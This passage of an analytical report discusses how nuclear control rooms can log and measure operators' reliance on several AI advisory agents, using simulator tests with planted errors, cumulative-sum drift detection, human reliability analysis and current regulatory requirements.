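Agent A could have corrected 40 mistakes, but operators accepted only 10 of the corrections. Agent B's advice led them to abandon a right answer in 5 cases out of 10. Operators' first answers also give a rough measure of difficulty that does not depend on the agents' performance. These answers were right in 57 of A's cases and 70 of B's, which suggests that A's cases were harder and that its lead in reliability is, if anything, understated.

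These measures leave out every case in which the operator and the agent agreed from the start. In three of those cases for A and ten for B, both were wrong. Such shared mistakes may be the most dangerous in a plant, because nobody disagrees. The measures also rest on few cases, such as the seven in A's column. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own judgement before seeing the advice, but a control room can ask this of operators only for some decisions.

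### Why a questionnaire is not enough

Operators' ratings of how far they trust each agent do not reliably predict their behaviour, though they would be much easier to collect than behavioural data. Even people's predictions of what they would do can be wrong. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not.

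Questionnaires can still help explain the log. If operators say they trust Agent A but rarely follow it, its answers may arrive too late to use. If they neither trust nor follow it, they may be reacting to an old failure. The questions have to name the agent and the task.

The first round of monitoring should come before the tool goes live. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University on energy control rooms, concludes that people begin to calibrate their trust before deployment. This conclusion rests on only three interviews and still needs testing, but a baseline takes little effort to collect.

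### What can distort the log

Reviewers may take weeks to establish whether advice was right, and sometimes they never can. A good outcome does not prove that the advice was right, because a plant can recover despite bad advice. Reviewers also tend to look at cases that caused trouble. If they judged all of Agent B's wrong advice but only half of its right advice, it would appear to be right in 40 cases out of 60, or 67 per cent, instead of 80 per cent. To avoid this, they can judge every incident and a random half of the uneventful cases, and count each of those uneventful cases twice. They should not see the agent's name or what the operator did, since either could influence their judgement.

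The log will never hold enough emergencies to measure an agent's error rate in them precisely. If an agent has advised in 30 emergencies without an error, its true error rate could still be almost 10 per cent. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) contrasts the 94 per cent correct answers that AI engineers speak of with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control needs. Demonstrating such a failure rate from a log would take about three million cases without an error. A control room can therefore use the log to find misplaced reliance, but not to prove that an agent is safe enough to depend on.

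An analyst should compare agents only on similar cases, and start a new count whenever an agent's model, instructions or documents change. If the change affects a shared component, every agent that uses it needs a new count. Frequent updates could leave each version with too few cases to judge, which is another reason to update less often.

Operators may also behave differently because they know they are being recorded. An operator may follow advice she doubts if a supervisor could use a rejected recommendation against her, or reject advice she would otherwise use if she expects blame for being misled. The plant can reduce both pressures by keeping the log out of disciplinary procedures, reporting results by agent instead of by person, and letting operators correct entries about themselves.

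Accountability can also help. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, while merely complying with a procedure did not protect them in the same way. A log that asks for a short reason after an important decision may encourage this sense of accountability, whereas one that requires a ticked box after every message will probably encourage mere compliance.

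### Planting errors in a simulator

In a simulator, the instructor knows in advance which advice is wrong, so there is no wait to find out whether the advice was correct. Instructors can use the deliberate failures described earlier, which teach operators about an agent, to measure how often operators follow the agent when it is wrong.

Suppose 20 crews face the same loss of feedwater. In 10 sessions, Agent A wrongly reports that an entry condition holds, and in the other 10, Agent B gives the same wrong report in the same words. Since only the name differs, any systematic difference in how often crews follow the report must come from what they think of the agents. Instructors should also include correct but surprising advice, because a crew could pass a test containing only errors by rejecting everything.

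Simulator tests with few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often operators follow wrong advice. If operators follow 10 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so they probably check advice more than they would on a routine shift. Including sessions without planted errors would weaken this expectation.

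Stein summarises several similar tests in medicine. When researchers manipulated the output of a system for reading electrocardiograms, the accuracy of junior doctors who used it fell from 57 to 48 per cent. In a large randomised study with written cases, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no significant difference. A second person may not help either. In an experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

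Bye suggests what he calls a "wild idea" of giving operators good and bad advice in random order so that they stay active and alert. In a simulator this would be a planted-error test, but in a working control room it would make the agent less reliable. If 5 per cent of Agent A's messages were deliberately wrong, its reliability would fall from 90 to about 85 per cent, and operators would have good reason to trust it less. They might also dismiss a true but surprising warning as another test.

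### Detecting drift

An agent can become less reliable without any announced change, for example because the plant's equipment no longer matches its documents. An analyst who checks for this with an ordinary significance test every week will raise too many false warnings. If each test has the usual 5 per cent risk of a false warning, testing a growing record ten times raises the risk of at least one to nearly one in five.

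A cumulative-sum test is designed for repeated checking. Suppose Agent A normally errs in 10 per cent of cases, and an analyst wants to detect a rise to 25 per cent. A wrong answer is 2.5 times as likely at the higher error rate as at the normal one, and a right answer is only 0.83 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.92 and −0.18, or roughly 5 to −1. The analyst starts the score at zero, adds 5 points for each wrong answer and subtracts 1 for each right answer, never letting the score fall below zero. The test gives a warning when the score reaches 15.

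Three errors in a row would reach the threshold, as would four errors in eight cases if right and wrong answers alternated. If the agent has not changed, a false warning will occur about once in 250 judged cases. If its error rate has risen to 25 per cent, the warning will come after 23 cases on average. One crew with four judged cases a week would need about six weeks to reach 23 cases, and five such crews together would need just over one week. Any delay in the verdicts adds to these times. A higher threshold would produce fewer false warnings but take longer to detect a real decline.

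The analyst can run the same kind of test on reliance. This test works faster because it needs no verdicts. If operators suddenly follow Agent A much less often, they may have noticed a fault before the reviewers did. They may also be reacting to one bad night or to another agent's error. Raees and Papangelis observe that most studies measure reliance at fixed points and that researchers know little about how it develops over time.

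### What should happen after a warning

When an agent's reliability appears to have fallen, an engineer should first check the components it shares with other agents, because the same fault may affect those agents too. Meanwhile, the crews need a specific warning, such as "since Tuesday's update, the procedure agent has misjudged entry conditions more often; document search is unaffected". The plant can then return to the previous version, restrict the agent to tasks it still does well, or switch it off. It should restart the count after any repair.

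If only reliance has changed, a supervisor should ask the crews why before trying to correct them. They may know that a sensor is unreliable or that the agent has become slow. If they have no such reason, a summary of the agent's recent record or a simulator session may help. Telling them to follow the agent more often would raise the reliance figure without making them better at judging each answer.

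A named person must have the authority to take these steps, including withdrawing an agent. Otherwise, a drift test only adds another alarm. The Aalborg thesis, again based on three interviews, attributes poor integration of AI into control rooms mainly to governance.

### Trust in a safety assessment

Nuclear plants already use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability of human error in each important task. Analysts use these estimates in a probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates how combinations of equipment failures and human errors could cause an accident. An AI adviser changes some of these probabilities, and its effect depends partly on how much operators trust it.

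SPAR-H, a widely used American method, starts from a basic error probability, such as 1 per cent for a diagnosis, and multiplies it by factors for time pressure, stress, training and other conditions. *Performance Shaping Factors*, a page of the Nuclear AI Wiki, proposes new factors for AI-assisted work, including the AI's reliability and how well the operator's trust matches that reliability.

A fixed multiplier doesn't suit strong trust, which helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong. Suppose an operator who accepts nearly all advice fails in 0.5 per cent of cases when the advice is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong. With an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time, she fails in 2.5 per cent of all cases, which is worse than the basic 1 per cent. With an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time, she fails in 0.7 per cent. Her behaviour is the same with both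 agents, so no fixed multiplier for it would be correct.

*Report 5*, the wiki's summary of Hildebrandt's work on these methods, identifies a related problem. SPAR-H can adjust for the link between one human action and the next, but an adviser adds a third element, since the operator's response depends on both her earlier action and the recommendation. The summary considers another method, IDHEAS-ECA, easier to extend because it divides a task into mental functions and already includes teamwork. In the feedwater example, the functions could fail like this:

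| Function | How it could fail with several agents |
|---|---|
| Detection | The operator overlooks a real alarm after too many unimportant messages |
| Understanding | She thinks an agent is reading live data when it is using an old summary |
| Decision-making | She follows the procedure agent's wrong recommendation |
| Teamwork | The crew fails to resolve a conflict between two agents |

*Report 5* also calls for new branches in the event tree, the diagram that analysts use to trace how an accident could develop. One branch would cover whether the recommendation is right, and the next whether the operator follows it. The reliance log supplies the frequencies for both. For Agent B, the operator rejects right advice in 4 per cent of cases and follows wrong advice in 15 per cent, so she acts wrongly in 19 per cent. If operators treated B's right and wrong advice as before, that figure would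 be 26 per cent at 70 per cent reliability and 12 per cent at 90 per cent reliability. With two agents, separate logs are not enough, because the analyst also needs to know how often both agents are wrong together and what operators do when the agents disagree.

Bye is less convinced that AI requires new methods. He argues that most modern human reliability analysis starts from the person's role, which matters more than the technology's design, and that AI may not create failure modes beyond those of ordinary automation. He is probably right about the failure modes, since following wrong advice and missing an unreported fault are old problems. But the calculation still has to represent advice that may be right or wrong, which is harder with several agents.

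The larger obstacle is the lack of data. According to *Performance Shaping Factors*, there are no empirical data to support validated values for the AI-related factors, and *Report 5* describes all its figures as illustrative as of April 2026. Bye's paper, presented in July 2026, offers no values either and lists safety analysis of human-AI teams among the questions for the coming years. The wiki recommends simulator studies to fill the gap. Until that data is available, it recommends sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary the assumed values to see which matter most.

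### What regulators ask for

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) sets out principles shared by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, but is expressly neither a requirement nor guidance. The regulators advise developers and plants to think about how to manage trust and guard against complacency throughout a system's life, and suggest alarms for questionable performance. They call continuous monitoring essential, including of metrics such as accuracy and error rates, and recommend considering automated checks for drift.

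These principles do not call for monitoring people's reliance on each agent. The closest passage concerns modular design, which lets users track performance and trace a fault to one module. The regulators also state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They advise limiting what the AI can affect and placing more robust systems around it. For a control-room adviser, they would expect the plant to identify which existing standards apply and to address the gaps.

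The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its rules on human oversight do not apply yet. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to understand the systems' limits, monitor them, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

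An advisory tool may fall outside these rules. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat an infrastructure system as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its user is an officially designated critical entity. The guidelines exclude tools that only inform or support people, but they count detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor grid stability as high-risk. An alarm agent could therefore be covered, while a procedure agent on its own would not be.

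Splitting the tool into agents would not necessarily avoid the rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and do the same for agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

Article 14 refers throughout to "the high-risk AI system" and does not require monitoring each agent. It could be read as implying such monitoring, since an operator arguably cannot properly understand the limits of a tool whose agents differ widely in reliability unless she knows how each performs. Guidance on multi-agent systems does not necessarily fill this gap. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concentrates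 on how agents interact with one another and states that interaction with people is not its main focus.

It is also unclear how an inspector would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when a person understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that awareness of a bias is hard to enforce by law, and that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A reliance log would give an inspector more concrete evidence by showing how often operators followed wrong advice from each agent. It would also show how often they rejected correct advice, a danger that Article 14 does not mention.
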